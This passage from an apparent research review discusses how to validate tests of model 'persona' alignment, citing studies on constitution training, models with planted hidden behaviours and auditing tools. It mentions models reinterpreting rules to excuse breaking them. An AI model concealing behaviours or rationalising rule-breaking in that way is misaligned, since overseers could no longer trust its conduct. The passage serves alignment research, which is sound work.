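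No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the persona claim in this way. The closest is *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), which trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, on three constitutions with the same five rules, including rules about honesty and avoiding harm. One constitution gave no reasons for the rules, another said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the last derived four of them from the fifth, a commitment to American interests.

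The models did learn these different reasons, since one cited its constitution when asked to explain a choice and another cited benefits to America. But they differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty. Either the reasons didn't change the mechanism much, or tests of behavior alone couldn't detect the change. A commitment to one country's interests is also much narrower than a character. Khursheed and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Model Spec Midtraining*, which found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

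*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes models trained first on a charter with seven clauses and then on examples covering only five of them. On the two clauses without examples, training on the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27B Gemma model. If the models had learned the charter as one character, training on examples of five clauses should have raised compliance with the other two more reliably. But two clauses are a small sample, and the character may have been weak.

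Work on other planted behaviors suggests that a validation study would have to check whether its models actually show the behavior planted in them. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with hidden behaviors, built to evaluate tools for finding them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a screening of 13 of these models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. If a persona test had failed on the other six, we would have learned little about the test from those failures.

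Planting the behavior should also leave the rest of the model intact. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that one interpretability tool recovered planted behaviors better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. How researchers plant the behavior matters even when the behavior is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models with seven training methods. One tool identified the planted behavior 41.1% of the time in these models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. A validation study therefore needs to build each kind of model in several ways. Even if the study succeeds, it is unclear whether results on planted behaviors carry over to behaviors that arise naturally, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes.

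A test also has to distinguish a state that causes safe behavior from one that only predicts it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 small models that learned to classify strings of parentheses. Either counting the parentheses or tracking how they nest was enough to fit the training data. Internal structures predicted which rule a model would apply to new strings, even when the model didn't use them to apply it. A persona representation might likewise predict whether a model will behave safely in a new setting without mediating that behavior.

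Validation would also replace the invented pass rates with measured ones. Suppose researchers build 20 separate-rules models, and each of four tests passes six of them. If the tests were independent, the expected number of models passing all four would be 0.16, so most likely none would. If four models pass all four tests, the tests probably share a flaw, which researchers could look for by examining those models.
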